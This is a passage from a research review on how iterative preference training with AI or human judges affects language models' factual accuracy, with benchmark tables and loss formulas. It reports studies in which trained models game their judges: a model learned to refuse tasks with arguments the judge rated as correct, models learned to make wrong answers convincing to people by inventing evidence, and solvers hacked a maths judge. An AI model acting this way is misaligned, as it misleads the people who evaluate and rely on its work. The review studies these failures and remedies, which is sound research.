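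The model's judgement improved over the same rounds by the usual measure. Yuan and colleagues compared its scores with human rankings of held-out Open Assistant answers. The scores and rankings agreed on 78.7% of pairs at the start, 80.4% after the first round and 81.7% after the second. The model became slightly better at predicting which answers people prefer while its measured recall of facts fell. Evidently, closer agreement with people about overall quality is not a good sign that a model is getting better at judging facts.

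### Self-play training of Mistral and Llama 3

Wu and colleagues used a fixed judge, PairRM, for all three rounds of training. PairRM is a small model (0.4 billion parameters) that other researchers had trained on human preferences to compare two answers. Each round used about 20,000 new prompts. The current model wrote five answers to each prompt, and training used the best and the worst. Wu and colleagues applied their own method, self-play preference optimization (SPPO), to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. For comparison, they also trained the Mistral model with iterative DPO and a related method, IPO.

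The three methods differ only in the loss. Let $a = \beta\,d(y_w)$ and $b = \beta\,d(y_l)$, where $d$ is the shift in log-probability defined earlier, so that $a$ measures how much more probable the preferred answer has become and $b$ does the same for the rejected one. If the judge is certain of its choice, the losses for one pair are

$$\text{DPO: } -\log\sigma(a-b), \qquad \text{IPO: } (a-b-1)^2, \qquad \text{SPPO: } \left(a-\tfrac12\right)^2 + \left(b+\tfrac12\right)^2.$$

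DPO always rewards a wider gap between the preferred and rejected answers. IPO has a target gap of exactly 1. SPPO has the same target, but it also requires the preferred answer to become more probable than it was. The same judge can therefore affect factual accuracy differently under each method.

The table gives percentage scores on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. The starting points are the released models before any of this training.

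| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Answer length, start to round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, SPPO | 51.65 | 54.96 | 56.48 | 58.04 | 1,899 to 2,066 |
| Mistral-7B, SPPO | 66.85 | 69.40 | 69.55 | 69.97 | 1,676 to 2,163 |
| Mistral-7B, iterative DPO | 66.85 | 68.39 | 67.84 | 67.89 | 1,676 to 2,189 |
| Mistral-7B, IPO | 66.85 | 68.60 | 66.30 | 67.12 | 1,676 to 2,760 |

With SPPO, both models improved in every round. Llama made about half of its gain in the first round, and Mistral made nearly all of its gain then. Iterative DPO also helped at first, but then lost about a third of its gain. IPO fell below the starting point in the second round but finished slightly above it.

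Other abilities showed a different pattern. The leaderboard that supplied these figures averages six benchmarks, and Wu and colleagues note that Mistral's average fell after the first or second round with all three methods. The largest loss was in grade-school mathematics, where the score under iterative DPO fell from 40.33% after the first round to 32.30% after the third. Like Yuan and colleagues, they mention an alignment tax, and they conclude that training towards human preferences may not help general performance and can harm it.

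### Why recall and truthfulness can diverge

A judge with no knowledge of its own could still raise a model's score on TruthfulQA. Training data that contains the claim that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis usually contains the refutation too. If the judge favours careful explanations, it will tend to choose the refutation, and each round will make the model more likely to give it. The same preference helps little with a question about who received an award in a given year, because a careful tone doesn't supply the name. This explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it.

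The scoring also differs. On Natural Questions, the model must write a short answer that matches the reference. The leaderboard runs TruthfulQA as a multiple-choice test in which the model writes nothing. The score is the true answers' share of the total probability the model gives to the listed answers. A change in writing style can therefore lower the Natural Questions score without affecting the TruthfulQA score.

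The choice of benchmark can't fully explain the difference, because scores on some tests that both studies ran also moved in opposite directions. ARC-Challenge fell by 4.4 points in two rounds of self-rewarding, but it rose by 1.7 points on Mistral and 2.9 on Llama 3 in three rounds of SPPO. HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, shows the same pattern. The training set-ups were very different. Yuan and colleagues started from a model with only light training in following instructions and let it judge itself. Wu and colleagues started from models that their developers had already tuned extensively, and used a judge that never changed. Neither group ran the other's factual benchmark, so these studies don't show whether SPPO would have protected recall or whether self-rewarding would have raised TruthfulQA scores.

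MMLU is the only broad knowledge test that both studies used, and scores hardly changed in either. The largest change was a 0.7-point drop for Mistral over three rounds of SPPO. These rounds of training seem to have changed the models' knowledge less than the way they express it.

Neither factual benchmark requires a long answer, where the model has the most room to invent. Wu and colleagues print a few of Mistral's answers from each round, which give a glimpse of what the scores don't measure. One prompt asks who the soap-opera character Roman Brady is and lists the actors who have played him, with their years in the role. The original model mostly repeats these facts, and the answers after rounds one and two add little. The answer after round three is more than twice as long as the original. It adds that the first actor's years featured storylines about romantic relationships and business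 dealings. These claims may well be true, but nothing in the prompt supports them.

In another example, a doctor whose father is a doctor named Richard Burke comes in to see a patient, and the model has to identify how the doctor who enters is related to Richard. The original model makes Richard the son. The answer after round one corrects this. The answer after round three first states that the two are unrelated, then gives the correct code for parent and child. Both this example and the previous one were hand-picked and involve reading a supplied text, so they are weak evidence of how often such changes happen. But errors like these could appear or disappear on a large scale without affecting the TruthfulQA score.

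### What happens to the training signal in later rounds

Both studies stopped after two or three rounds. Later work examines what the judge is comparing as the rounds go on and gives several reasons to doubt that early trends will continue.

In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tracked the preference pairs through four rounds of self-rewarding training on Llama 3.1 8B. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the preferred and rejected answers, and the gap between their scores shrank to a ninth of its original size. Both answers come from the latest model, so the rejected ones improve along with the preferred ones, and the model's answers also become less varied.

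This weakens DPO for a simple reason. The training step for one pair is proportional to

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x),$$

the direction that makes the preferred answer more probable minus the direction that makes the rejected one more probable. If the two answers are nearly the same, the directions nearly cancel. Wang and colleagues prove that the difference is at most a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the two answers, so the step shrinks to nothing as the representations converge. In a real run they only move closer, which would slow the training without stopping it. For factual accuracy, this would mean that errors which survive the first rounds tend to stay, because the two answers in a pair increasingly share them.

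Wang and colleagues keep the preferred and rejected answers distinct. They take rejected answers from the original model when those score lower, and preferred answers from a temporary, further-trained copy of the current model when those score higher. Their method reached 54.43% on TruthfulQA, compared with 51.77% for the best ordinary self-rewarding model. Both used the same kind of judge, so the choice of answers to compare can apparently affect truthfulness even when nobody checks facts.

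A fixed judge can also be overconfident about similar answers. *S-SPPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on pairs from SPPO training, PairRM often strongly favored one of two answers with almost the same meaning. SPPO uses the judge's win probability as a training target, so the model learns from these preferences as if they reflected real differences in quality. On Llama 3, the AlpacaEval win rate rose in every round, from 31.7% after the first to 39.9% after the third. Over the same rounds, the score on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, fell from 31.0 to 30.1 and then 29.8, and the score on MT-Bench, a test of longer conversations scored out of 10, fell from 8.01 to 7.93. These declines are small, but the model's TruthfulQA score was still rising, so truthfulness on that test can evidently improve while some measures of general helpfulness get worse.

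The remedy in Chen and colleagues is to pull the judge's verdict towards a tie when the answers are alike. If $P$ is the judge's probability that one answer wins and $S$ is the similarity of the two answers, from 0 to 1, training uses

$$P_c = \tfrac12 + (1-S)\left(P - \tfrac12\right).$$

With $P = 0.95$ and $S = 0.9$, the target falls to 0.545. With this change, the Arena-Hard score rose from 30.0 to 31.5 between the first and third rounds, and the MT-Bench score rose from 8.03 to 8.22. Chen and colleagues report no factual benchmark, and the likely effect on factual accuracy depends on the judge. Two biographies that differ only in the birthplace are very similar, so the rule would almost entirely discard the judge's preference between them. This is sensible if the judge can't identify the correct birthplace, because its verdict is then noise, but otherwise it wastes the clearest training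 signal available. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty in mathematics, where a single minus sign can change the meaning, but say their rule can only weaken a preference, never reverse it.

Two ways of measuring a self-rewarding model's preferences can give conflicting results. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared two methods on the same Mistral model. One asks the model to score the answers. The other uses the reward implicit in DPO, which depends on how much more probable each answer has become relative to the reference model. On newly sampled pairs, the two methods disagreed 49.5% of the time in the first round, 50.3% in the second and 52.5% in the third, which is about the rate expected if they chose at random. If both methods picked the better answer 70% of the time and made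 their mistakes independently, they would disagree on only 42% of pairs.

This is hard to reconcile with the 81.7% agreement with human rankings in Yuan and colleagues' experiment. The two experiments used models of different sizes, but they also used different kinds of answers. Yuan and colleagues tested their judge on answers written by people, which probably vary a good deal in quality, while Zhou and colleagues used pairs of answers from one model, which are the pairs that matter for the next round. A judge may be good at telling a strong human answer from a weak one and still do little better than chance when choosing between two of its own.

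### Fragile self-judgement

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, measured how reliable a self-judging model has to be. Their results include MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. The judging prompt asks whether the response answers the question correctly, not whether it is generally helpful, so the results give some idea of what happens when a model judges itself on accuracy alone.

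Over three rounds, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, rose from 62.4% to 69.6%. Its verdicts on its own answers agreed with GPT-5's in 89.4% of cases at the start and 91.0% by the end. The 7-point rise in accuracy is far larger than any change in MMLU scores in the two 2024 studies. This may be partly because the training and test questions came from the same collection. Yuan and colleagues blamed their flat or falling scores on a mismatch between training and test questions.

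The gain disappeared when Zhu and colleagues repeated the training with prompts selected or altered to make the model's verdicts less reliable, leaving everything else unchanged. Qwen3-4B finished at 58.8% in one version and 55.6% in the other, both below its starting point. Llama 3.1 8B, whose verdicts matched GPT-5's only 70.2% of the time at the start, fell from 41.9% to 27.7% and 19.7%. These were deliberate stress tests, and ordinary training data would rarely be so unfavourable, but they show that the same procedure can raise or lower a model's accuracy depending on the prompts used.

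Zhu and colleagues used a safety task, in which the model judges whether answers are harmful, to separate the effect of bad verdicts from that of a changing judge. They reversed some of Llama 3.1 8B's verdicts to control how often it was right. When the model initially agreed with GPT-5 in 84.8% of cases, the quality of its answers improved over three rounds. At 80.6% agreement, quality barely changed, and at 72.1% it fell by 13.3 points. Nearly all of that fall, 12.8 points, came after the first round. In a comparison run with a frozen judge, quality fell by only 0.1 points after the first round, so the larger fall depended on the judge changing along with the model. This is good evidence that self-judging can amplify errors from round to round, as the theory predicts. The level of agreement at which quality starts to fall does not carry over to factual questions, or even to other models.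 Llama 3.2 3B, with none of its verdicts reversed, got steadily worse from a starting agreement of 71.8%.

### How much of the change could be noise

Yuan and colleagues and Wu and colleagues report one training run per method and give no error bars, but rough ones can be estimated. The usual closed-book version of Natural Questions has about 3,600 test questions. If Yuan and colleagues used it, random variation in the choice of questions gives a standard error of about 1.1 points on the difference between two scores, or less because both models answer the same questions. The fall of 3.6 points over two rounds is too large to be explained by that variation, but the 1.2 points lost in the second round could be.

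TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, so the standard error of a difference between two scores can be as high as 2.5 points, although it is probably smaller here. Llama 3's gain of 6.4 points is well above that. Mistral's gain of 3.1 points with SPPO is less certain, and the changes of about half a point or less in the later rounds of iterative DPO could easily be due to chance.

Repeating the training would add further variation, and one comparison suggests that it would be considerable. Snorkel, an AI company, had already released a model trained with three rounds of iterative DPO, and Wu and colleagues copied its set-up, including the version of Mistral and the judge. Snorkel's model scored 70.86% on TruthfulQA, 3.0 points more than Wu and colleagues' own iterative DPO model and slightly more than SPPO. The two iterative DPO models thus differed by about as much as SPPO improved Mistral in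 total, so these runs are not good evidence that SPPO makes a model more truthful than DPO does.

The developers also selected models for helpfulness. Yuan and colleagues decided when to stop each round by having another model, Claude 2, compare answers, and Wu and colleagues chose their training settings by PairRM's win rate. None of the developers selected a model for its factual scores, so one who did might lose less recall, or gain more truthfulness, with the same judge.

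The greatest uncertainty is about long answers, because none of these studies checked the individual claims in them. The self-rewarding model's answers grew from 1,092 characters to 2,552. If the number of claims grew in proportion and the same share of them was false, each answer would contain 2.3 times as many false claims, and neither Natural Questions nor TruthfulQA would measure the increase.

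## Experiments that change the judge and compare the error rates

### Counting the false claims

The self-rewarding experiments did not show whether longer answers contain more false statements. Lin and colleagues tested this with one round of nearly the same method, in which Llama 2 70B again scored its own answers for general quality. They then repeated the round with a second judge that checked facts.

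The second judge split an answer into claims, looked up text relevant to each one and measured the share of claims that were correct. Lin and colleagues applied it only to prompts that call for facts, so a request for a story about a pig on the moon produced no factual preference pairs. They also discarded any factual pair whose two answers differed by more than half a point in general quality.

They tested the models on 241 factual requests from AlpacaEval and 183 requests for biographies. The table gives factual precision and the average numbers of true and false claims per answer.

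| Training | Biographies: precision | True / false | Factual requests: precision | True / false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human answers | 44.7% | 21.1 / 26.8 | 38.6% | 16.7 / 29.0 |
| then DPO, general judge | 42.3% | 24.6 / 35.0 | 41.6% | 22.9 / 34.6 |
| then DPO, fact judge | 47.1% | 19.8 / 23.9 | 48.2% | 17.5 / 19.0 |
| then DPO, both judges | 44.9% | 23.7 / 30.3 | 45.0% | 23.1 / 28.7 |
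| Fact-aware imitation | 49.5% | 19.9 / 19.5 | 41.4% | 18.3 / 27.7 |
| then DPO, general judge | 46.3% | 24.0 / 28.7 | 43.9% | 21.6 / 28.8 |
| then DPO, both judges | 47.9% | 25.9 / 28.5 | 48.7% | 24.1 / 25.5 |

After one round of training with the general judge, the model won 72.9% of AlpacaEval comparisons against the version from before that round. The biographies it wrote were 22% longer and contained 31% more false claims. On average, each biography had 11.7 more claims than before, but only 3.5 more true ones.

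Training with the fact judge alone reduced false claims but made the model less helpful, and it won 40.8% of comparisons against the model trained with the general judge. Using both judges raised the win rate to 51.7%, so the factual pairs did not reduce measured helpfulness. But biographies still contained more false claims than before DPO (30.3, up from 26.8).

Lin and colleagues got a larger gain in precision by changing the imitation stage, where they replaced the human answers to prompts that call for facts with answers from the original Llama 2. A pilot study on a 7-billion-parameter model had suggested this change. When they ran DPO on the best and worst of the model's own biographies, selected by FActScore, precision rose from 37.9% to 41.6%. When they instead preferred biographies written with the help of retrieved documents over the model's unaided ones, precision fell from 35.7%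 to 23.5%, even though the preferred biographies were much more accurate (55.4% against 39.1%).

Lin and colleagues think the second version taught the model to state things it did not know. The two kinds of biography may also have differed in style, so the model could have learned to tell them apart during DPO without learning anything about truth. Either way, training a model to prefer more accurate answers isn't enough if it could not have written them itself. Repeated training on a model's own samples largely avoids this problem.

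### Why a general judge might add errors

The usual explanation is that judges favour detailed and confident answers, so training makes answers more detailed, which adds claims. On this explanation, the added claims are more often false because the answers already included the facts the model recalls most reliably.

**Judges and detail.** People only slightly prefer longer answers, but training can greatly amplify that preference. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that always choosing the longer answer matches about 57% of human choices in two large collections. Under the idealised update with $\beta = 0.1$, if a judge picks the longer of two equally likely answers 57% of the time, one round of training raises the longer answer's share from 50% to 94%.

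Language models prompted to act as judges can be far more biased. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) altered a model's answers to the Arena-Hard prompts and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. Changing one important fact in every answer lowered the model's score by 13%. Compressing the answers, with instructions to keep every factual claim, lowered it by 63%, and rewriting them sarcastically lowered it by 96%. Across four judging models, the overall verdict had a correlation of 0.999 with ratings for style, 0.88 with those for correctness and 0.11 with those for conciseness.

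The comparison is slightly unfair because one wrong fact leaves most of a long answer intact, whereas sarcasm spoils every sentence and compression may have removed useful explanation. Still, a judge that penalises brevity almost five times as heavily as a major error would do little to train a model to leave out doubtful claims.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on mathematics, reasoning and knowledge questions, adding a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" before some answers. All five preferred a plain wrong answer to the same wrong answer with the hedge. When the hedge came before the correct answer, their accuracy in picking that answer over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. Training with such a reward model would discourage a model from admitting doubt, even when the doubt is justified.

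The same experiments weaken the case against length. Fein and colleagues took correct solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, averaging 171 words, and had a model expand them to an average of 477. An older reward model favoured the expanded versions, but several newer ones penalised length so heavily that they sometimes scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and apparently overcorrected. Repeated rounds with one of these judges might well make answers shorter. However, expanding a mathematics solution adds no new facts, so the result may not hold for biographies.

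Judges can also favour a style with fewer checkable claims. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and prompted judges both favour vague answers much more than people do. Training towards vagueness could lower the measured rate of false claims while making the answers less useful.

In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, biographies became 22% longer and contained 24% more claims, so the added text was about as dense in claims as the rest.

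**The accuracy of added claims.** *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) tested a model on biographies of different lengths, without further training. Precision was 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at about 500. If the number of claims grows in proportion to length, about 10% of the claims in the second hundred words are false, nearly twice the share in the first hundred. A 500-word biography would then contain almost nine times as many false claims as a 100-word one.

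The decline was smaller when the model described well-defined facts, from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500. The size of the decline presumably depends on how much the model has learned about the subject. In examples from Lin and colleagues, the model trained with the general judge made many errors in a detailed biography of a little-known actress, but its detailed biography of a famous actor was mostly correct.

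But length can't explain every new error. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested released versions of Tülu 3, an open model family, from each stage of training. Answers were about three tokens long at every stage, too short to contain extra claims. Confident errors still rose from 0.28% to 1.16% after imitation training, before preference training began. In comparisons across Llama and Mistral models, preference training and reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards multiplied the number of confident errors by up to 13.7. The models' probabilities also became more concentrated at each stage, as the theory of sharpening predicts. Since checked rewards had a similar effect, a general-helpfulness judge can't be the only cause.

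*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) offers a way to separate the effects of the training stages, though it measures faithfulness to the assigned task, not factual recall. In a controlled run without safety data, imitation produced a gap of 8.7 percentage points, and one stage of DPO added 11.5. The paper attributes the reward model's bias against faithful factual content to the preference data and the reward model itself. Another algorithm trained on the same signal could pick up the same bias.

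### Correcting the preference labels

If the judge's mistakes cause the harm, correcting them should remove it. Chaduvula and colleagues tested this on seven open models with a method they call F-DPO. They trained the models for a single round on an existing set of preference pairs, so the models did not learn from their own new answers.

The data came from Skywork, a collection of about 80,000 pairs ranked by people and models. GPT-4o-mini labelled each answer as factual or hallucinated. Chaduvula and colleagues then added synthetic pairs in which a model had inserted two or three plausible errors into a correct answer. After balancing, they had 45,000 pairs.

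The first change is label flipping. If the preferred answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, the two swap places. The second is a factuality margin. Let $h$ be 1 for a hallucinated answer and 0 for a factual one, and let $\Delta h = h_l - h_w$. After flipping, $\Delta h$ is 1 if only the rejected answer is hallucinated, and 0 otherwise. The loss for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d(y_w) - d(y_l) - \lambda\,\Delta h\,]\big), \qquad \lambda = 100.$$

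This is ordinary DPO when both answers have the same label, but when the labels differ, the margin keeps the training signal strong. The size of each training step is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta[\,d(y_w)-d(y_l)-\lambda\Delta h\,])$. With $\beta = 0.1$, this factor starts at 0.5 under ordinary DPO and falls to 0.27 once the gap $d(y_w)-d(y_l)$ reaches 10. With the margin, it starts at almost 1 and falls to 0.5 only when the gap reaches 100. Pairs with different labels therefore keep influencing training long after the others have lost most of their influence.

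The table shows the hallucination rate on held-out prompts. Chaduvula and colleagues tested flipping by itself on only five of the models.

| Model | Before | Ordinary DPO | Flipping only | Flipping and margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 3.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 28.0% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 17.6% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 26.0% | 15.4% |
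| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | not tested | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.4% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | not tested | 11.6% |

Ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate in five of the seven models. Flipping is the cleanest test of the judge because it changes which answer wins without changing the loss. It lowered the rate in all five models tested, compared with ordinary DPO. For Qwen2-7B and Llama-3-8B, flipping did little more than reverse the increase from ordinary DPO, and most of their further improvement came from the margin. Gemma-2-2B hallucinated more after the full treatment than before it.

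Some of these differences could be chance. All the published rates are multiples of 0.2 percentage points, which suggests 500 test prompts. If so, Gemma-2-9B's increase under ordinary DPO is ten answers. The increases for Qwen2-7B and Gemma-2-2B are about twice their standard errors. The fall for Qwen3-8B is about four times its standard error, so the clearest effect of ordinary DPO in this table is an improvement.

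More seriously, GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so F-DPO trained the models towards answers that their grader would label as factual. An answer counted as hallucinated if it scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality. On a sample, GPT-4o-mini's scores correlated well with human ones ($r = 0.8$), but some of the prompts had little to do with facts. For one that asked for help with an illegal act, GPT-4o-mini gave a compliant answer 1 out of 10 and an answer that largely refused 9. Part of the measured fall in hallucinations may therefore be an increase in refusals.

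F-DPO's results were less impressive on AlpacaEval, a set of more ordinary requests. Qwen3-8B hallucinated in only 1.7% of its answers before training, and F-DPO raised this to 3.0%. F-DPO lowered the hallucination rate in four of the seven models and raised it in three. Ordinary DPO raised it in six, usually by a small amount.

TruthfulQA is a better check because its multiple-choice answers can be scored without GPT-4o-mini. Qwen2.5-14B picked the true answer 50.0% of the time before training, 47.2% after ordinary DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO. With 500 questions, the drop after ordinary DPO could easily be noise, but the gain after F-DPO probably isn't.

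### Where a general judge did little harm

Ordinary DPO reduced hallucinations in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-1B, the two models with the highest hallucination rates before training. It also reduced the share of Qwen3-8B's answers that GPT-4o-mini rated as inadequate in general, from 49% to 30%. If a model's answers are poor in many ways, training with a general judge can remove factual errors along with the other faults. The gain for Llama-3.2-1B was small, but its average hallucination rate over three training runs with different random seeds was 41.3%, still below the starting 43.2%.

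The results from Lin and colleagues also depend on the task. On factual requests from AlpacaEval, training with the general judge, which does not check facts, raised precision from 38.6% to 41.6%, but also raised the number of false claims per answer. The third test was FAVA, a set of 141 knowledge-heavy prompts. There, DPO with the general judge, applied after fact-aware imitation, raised the number of true claims per answer from 19.3 to 25.4, while false claims fell slightly, from 22.4 to 22.0.

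TruthfulQA scores hardly moved in the same study. The share of probability the model gave to true answers rose from 45.7% to 46.0% after DPO with the general judge. This fits the earlier finding that resistance to popular misconceptions can hold steady or improve even when other kinds of accuracy decline.

Biographies may fare worse because they require names and dates the model has rarely seen, whereas extra detail in an explanation can draw on common knowledge. Neither team tested this directly.

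Results on broad knowledge tests are less favourable than those on FAVA. Feuer and colleagues ran one round of DPO on each of three Llama 3 8B models, using a public set of general preference pairs. Average scores on world-knowledge benchmarks fell from 25.5 to 24.5, from 23.6 to 21.8 and from 23.2 to 21.4. These drops are small but exceed the reported uncertainty of about half a point. Arena-Hard scores rose for all three models, in one case from 18.0 to 40.8.

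### Human judges make similar mistakes

Replacing the model judge with people doesn't solve the problem, because training can exploit human weaknesses too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models in continuous runs of reinforcement learning. The two tasks were answering two-option questions about a long passage, with an argument for the chosen answer, and writing programs. Neither tests factual recall, since the passage supplies the facts for the first.

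For the questions, one reward model was trained on general human preferences and another on human verdicts on similar arguments. For programming, the reward depended on passing two simple tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study. After training, Wen and colleagues gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer and 10 students ten minutes to judge each program.

| | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers approved, before | After |
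|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The answers became barely more correct. The last two columns compare approval on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder problems can't explain the increase. The models became better at making wrong answers look right, for instance by inventing more convincing evidence and arguing more consistently.

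When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself in a control run, the trained models were right more often, and their wrong answers misled people far less.

Wen and colleagues did not collect new human labels and train again, but their results suggest that doing so would not have helped much. With the general reward, people misjudged 40.8% of the original model's answers and 48.2% of the trained model's. A second round of human labels would therefore have contained more mistakes than the first, unless the evaluators had more time or better tools.

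### Long runs against a fixed judge

A judge can also look reliable at the start of training and fail later. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges that write out their reasoning before scoring stay more reliable than judges that score immediately, using online reinforcement learning runs of up to 1,200 steps.

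The researchers used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores from 0 to 9. They then trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters against each smaller judge and had gpt-oss-120b score the results. The tasks were general instructions. Accuracy was one of several criteria in the judge's prompt, but the researchers did not test factual recall separately.

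Most models trained with judges that did not reason eventually reached the highest possible training score. In every case, the stronger judge's scores rose at first and then declined. Larger training judges delayed the decline and allowed a higher peak, but neither they nor a penalty for drifting from the reference model prevented the decline.

With the best reasoning judges, the stronger judge's scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. Ordinary tests of the judges would not have predicted this difference. The table shows their agreement with gpt-oss-120b, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, alongside what happened in training.

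| Judge | Agreement before training | Stronger judge's score during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with scoring guides | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning, never shown gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 86.0 | Reward hacking similar to the judges without reasoning |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

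Liu and colleagues read over 100 outputs from a model trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found that its answers had not improved. The model had stopped doing the tasks and had learned to refuse requests with arguments that led the judge to rate the refusals as correct. The method also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which rated this model's answers above those of a much stronger system in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons.

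The stronger judge's rising score was therefore a sign of more general reward hacking. Checking a trained model with a better judge is common practice, but here it entirely missed a problem that a test against known answers would have revealed.

Such a test is possible in mathematics. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style problems. A smaller, frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each solution was correct, and its verdicts were the reward. The researchers had the right answers but used them only to measure accuracy. The training was continuous and did not involve factual recall.

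In the ordinary version, reward rose throughout while accuracy peaked and then declined. The judge also became worse at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP\cdot TN - FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, $TN$ the wrong ones it rejects, $FP$ the wrong ones it accepts, and $FN$ the correct ones it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness scores 0.

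An invented example shows how the three measures can diverge. Suppose 70 of 100 early solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 9 of the 30 wrong ones. The reward is 72% and the MCC is 0.61. Later, only 65 of 100 solutions are correct, but the same judge accepts 64 of those and 30 of the 35 wrong ones. The reward rises to 94%, while accuracy falls by five points and the MCC falls to 0.26.

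The proposed remedy is debate, in which the same model also acts as a critic that sees each solution and argues that it is wrong before the judge decides. The critic's reward is the share of the judge's votes that the solver fails to win. With debate, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy did not collapse after its peak. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without debate and 77.3% when Kenton and colleagues used the known answers as the reward.

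Some of the added stability may come from the training settings rather than from debate itself. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so the model had less opportunity to exploit the judge in a given number of steps. Debate was less robust with an even weaker judge, but letting the solver reply to the critic largely made up for this.

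Kenton and colleagues also found that showing the judge two solutions side by side, as most preference training does, led to faster reward hacking than showing it one. In early debate runs without a word limit, the critic won nearly every time by writing at length. The familiar preference for long answers therefore also appeared in mathematics, where a longer argument is no more likely to be right.

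Debate may help less with factual recall. A critic can find a skipped step by reading the solution, but identifying a wrong birth date requires the right date, or at least a reason to doubt the one given. A critic that shares the solver's parameters usually has the same gaps in knowledge. With the weakened judge, the critic often invented flaws and the judge accepted them. An invented correction to a date would be just as hard for such a judge to detect.

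## Results when the judge is the model's own confidence

When a model answers the same question differently each time, the inconsistency indicates low confidence and can be measured without an outside source. Several teams have used consistency, or related signs of confidence, to judge factual accuracy in preference training. Nearly all their results come from a single round. One team trained for a second round, measured accuracy again, and found that part of the first round's gain had disappeared.

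### Three measures of confidence

The most common measure of confidence is agreement among sampled answers. A claim that appears in most of 30 biographies of the same person is more likely to be true than a claim that appears once. Tian and colleagues measured agreement by asking a separate question about each claim, while later methods compare the sampled answers with one another.

A second measure is the probability the model gives to a claim being true. *Self-Alignment for Factuality* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) shows the model a question and a proposed answer, asks it to choose between "A. True" and "B. False", and uses the probability of "A" as the score, written p(True). This could work where agreement fails, because recognising a right answer may be easier than producing one.

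The third measure is the reward implied by DPO's own changes to an answer's probability. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, used it to rank a model's answers for two further rounds. They replaced the reference each time, so the reward in round $t$ and the idealised result of training on it are

$$r_t(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{t-2}(y\mid x)}, \qquad \pi_t(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)\times\frac{\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{t-2}(y\mid x)}.$$

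Each round therefore repeats the previous round's change. If the original preference data doubled the odds of a fabrication, every later round would double them again. The model's confidence here reflects what the first judge preferred, which is different from how likely a claim is to be true.

The implied reward also favoured length. The preferred answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones, until a length penalty cut the difference to 21. With that penalty, and with some of the original preference pairs mixed into each round, Llama 3 8B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 18.2% to 25.1% and then 27.6%. The model did not improve steadily beyond three rounds, and the study did not test factual accuracy. The studies that did test it used agreement or p(True) instead of the implied reward.

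### From a biography to preference pairs

The method of Zhang and colleagues works as follows for one person in the training set:

1. The model writes 30 biographies.
2. GPT-3.5 splits each biography into single claims and turns each claim into a question.
3. The judge gives each claim a p(True) score as an answer to its question.
4. The average over all claims becomes the biography's score.
5. The 30 biographies are ranked. For Llama 2 7B, the top half count as preferred and the bottom half as rejected, and every combination forms a pair, which gives 15 × 15 = 225 pairs before ties drop out.
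6. DPO trains the model on the pairs.

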